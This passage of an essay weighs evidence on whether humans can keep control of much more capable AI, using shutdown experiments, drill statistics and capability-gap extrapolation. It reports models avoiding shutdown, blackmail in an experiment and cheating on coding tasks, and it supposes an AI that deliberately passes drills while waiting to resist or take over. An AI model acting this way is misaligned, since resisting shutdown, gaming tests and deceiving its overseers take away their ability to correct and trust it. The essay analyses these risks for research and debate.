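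Both sides can claim the July incident as support because neither had predicted what such an incident would look like. They could make those predictions for the next generation of models. If gradual correction works, overseers should catch similar failures earlier and with less damage, even as the models improve. If the argument from superiority is right, repairs should hold for a while and then fail against more capable systems, and overseers should discover each failure later than the last.

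Experiments on shutdown test the motive premise more directly. Some leading models have avoided shutdown, in a few cases even after instructions to allow it. Thorstad notes that most of the stubborn resistance in the largest study came from one of its 13 models, and that the task involved no serious harm. In a separate experiment on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance, as did explaining the reason for the shutdown. This suggests that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, rather than determined to keep running. The result is reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show what a more capable model would do if it understood the instruction perfectly and had a conflicting goal.

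### What a shutdown drill can show

Regular drills are an obvious way to test an off switch, but a successful drill is surprisingly weak evidence. Let one view be that some lever will keep working at any gap, and the other that the argument from superiority is correct. Both expect most drills on today's systems to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a routine drill succeeds with probability 0.95 on the first view and 0.9 on the second. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by

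0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.06

Someone who began with even odds would now give the first view a 51% chance.

A harder test can be much more informative. Suppose that people give an AI a real opportunity and reason to resist, without telling it that this is a test, and that the lever fails with probability 0.05 on the first view and 0.3 on the second. A failure multiplies the odds in favour of the argument from superiority by

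0.3 / 0.05 = 6

and takes someone from even odds to 86%. The table compares the two tests, and all its inputs are invented.

| Test | Failure expected if some lever has a floor | Failure expected if the argument from superiority is correct | Effect of a success on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine drill | 5% | 10% | 1.06 times better for levers | 2 times worse for levers |
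| Harder test | 5% | 30% | 1.36 times better for levers | 6 times worse for levers |

The two groups of forecasters were asked about catastrophe rather than levers, but if evidence of this strength applied to their question, three failures of the harder test would move a sceptic from 0.12% to about 21%. It would take about 99 successful routine drills to move a concerned expert the other way. This assumes each drill provides independent evidence, which repeated drills in the same building would not.

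A shutdown drill also leaves out the steps most likely to fail. Somebody has already decided to hold it, so it doesn't test whether people would notice a hidden problem or agree to switch off a valuable service. It mainly tests whether the order reaches the right person and the machines stop. These steps are worth testing, because a drill may reveal that an organisation lacks the right contact details, but a larger capability gap threatens them least.

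A run of successes in earnest is not conclusive either. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing the risk of repeated oversight as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. If oversight fails irreversibly on 10% of occasions, the half-life is

log(0.5) / log(0.9) ≈ 6.6 occasions

So an organisation with that dangerously high failure rate would still have a 53% chance of six successes in a row, the same record expected from an organisation with almost no risk.

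Defenders of the argument from superiority sometimes say that a patient AI would pass every drill on purpose. If they expect 99% of drills to succeed and the other side expects 95%, a success slightly favours their position, and a failure counts against it by five to one. They also can't treat an AI that openly resists a drill as confirmation unless they said in advance that they expected some AIs to be patient and others clumsy, and roughly in what proportion.

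### From small gaps to large ones

All the available evidence comes from gaps that people have survived, and two levers can behave identically at those gaps but very differently beyond them. For example, one lever might follow the chess curve with a 400-point head start, while a second follows the same curve down to 30%, at a gap of about 550 points, and then stays there. At 1,200 points, the first works 1% of the time and the second 30%. Researchers could not tell these levers apart with any number of games from the 274-point range that Engels and colleagues covered.

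The AI's behaviour may also change with the gap. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI that people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Barnett and colleagues answer that most technologies develop in small steps. They give Microsoft as an example of something between the two regimes, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

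Barnett and colleagues may be right about how an AI's ability grows but wrong about how its behaviour changes. If an AI waits until resistance would probably succeed, its ability could grow smoothly while it obeys perfectly, and then its behaviour could change suddenly. But if there were many such systems, some would probably act too early, so a long period without premature attempts would be evidence against the danger.

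Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Most experiments hold the overseers' methods fixed, whereas in practice people repair methods that fail. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found problems in use and corrected them. A curve drawn in 2025 would leave out every later improvement in monitoring. Those improvements may not keep pace with AI capabilities, but the curve can't show whether they will.

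Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the gap as the difference between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. They emphasise that neither has an agreed measure. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have started with a wide margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. They also warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. By that standard, an experiment in which a monitor misses a flaw in a program is evidence about detection, and showing that people could not have cut the power afterwards takes separate evidence.

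The persuasion experiments, forecasting contests and odds games in chess face the same difficulty, because each covers either a modest gap or a contest with fixed rules. Researchers could reduce it by predicting results at larger gaps before measuring them. For instance, they could repeat the four oversight games with the strongest models of late 2026 and check whether success at a gap of 400 falls to about 10% in three of the games. If the predictions held, extrapolating a little further would be more reasonable. If success rates levelled off above chance, people who believe oversight has a minimum success rate would have their first direct evidence.

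### Testing the argument before it is too late

The most serious complaint about the argument from superiority is that nobody can test it in time. To test its conclusion directly, people would have to try to control a misaligned AI far more capable than themselves. If the argument is correct, they would find out by losing control of the AI.

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, but they object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current models, including blackmail in an experiment and regular cheating on coding tasks. They say this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human, so they also fit an AI that has picked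 up human habits.

They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers train them to seem friendly whatever their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have long experience of colleagues and none of AIs that could seize power if they chose. But the objection is sound, because if bad behaviour is evidence for hidden motives, good behaviour must be at least some evidence against them. In the harder test above, a success is still evidence, though much weaker evidence than a failure.

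People can test most of the premises without testing the conclusion, which is the best answer to the complaint. They can find out whether resistance to shutdown grows or disappears as models become more capable, whether independent attackers can defeat every step of a particular oversight method, and whether the success rate of oversight keeps falling at the next capability gap that researchers can safely study. They can also measure how fast AI improves once it does most of the research, and how early overseers catch each new kind of failure. If several of these results counted against the argument, a reasonable person would lose confidence in it long before anyone built a superintelligence.

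That answer is incomplete because it still requires extrapolating from the largest gap people have tested to the much larger gaps in the argument. But the claim that a means of oversight keeps some effectiveness however large the gap requires the same extrapolation, and an optimist can't check it safely either. The concerned forecasters have at least shown that people who fear AI can say in advance what would make them less worried. They have said they will be less worried if, by 2030, evaluators have found no AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.
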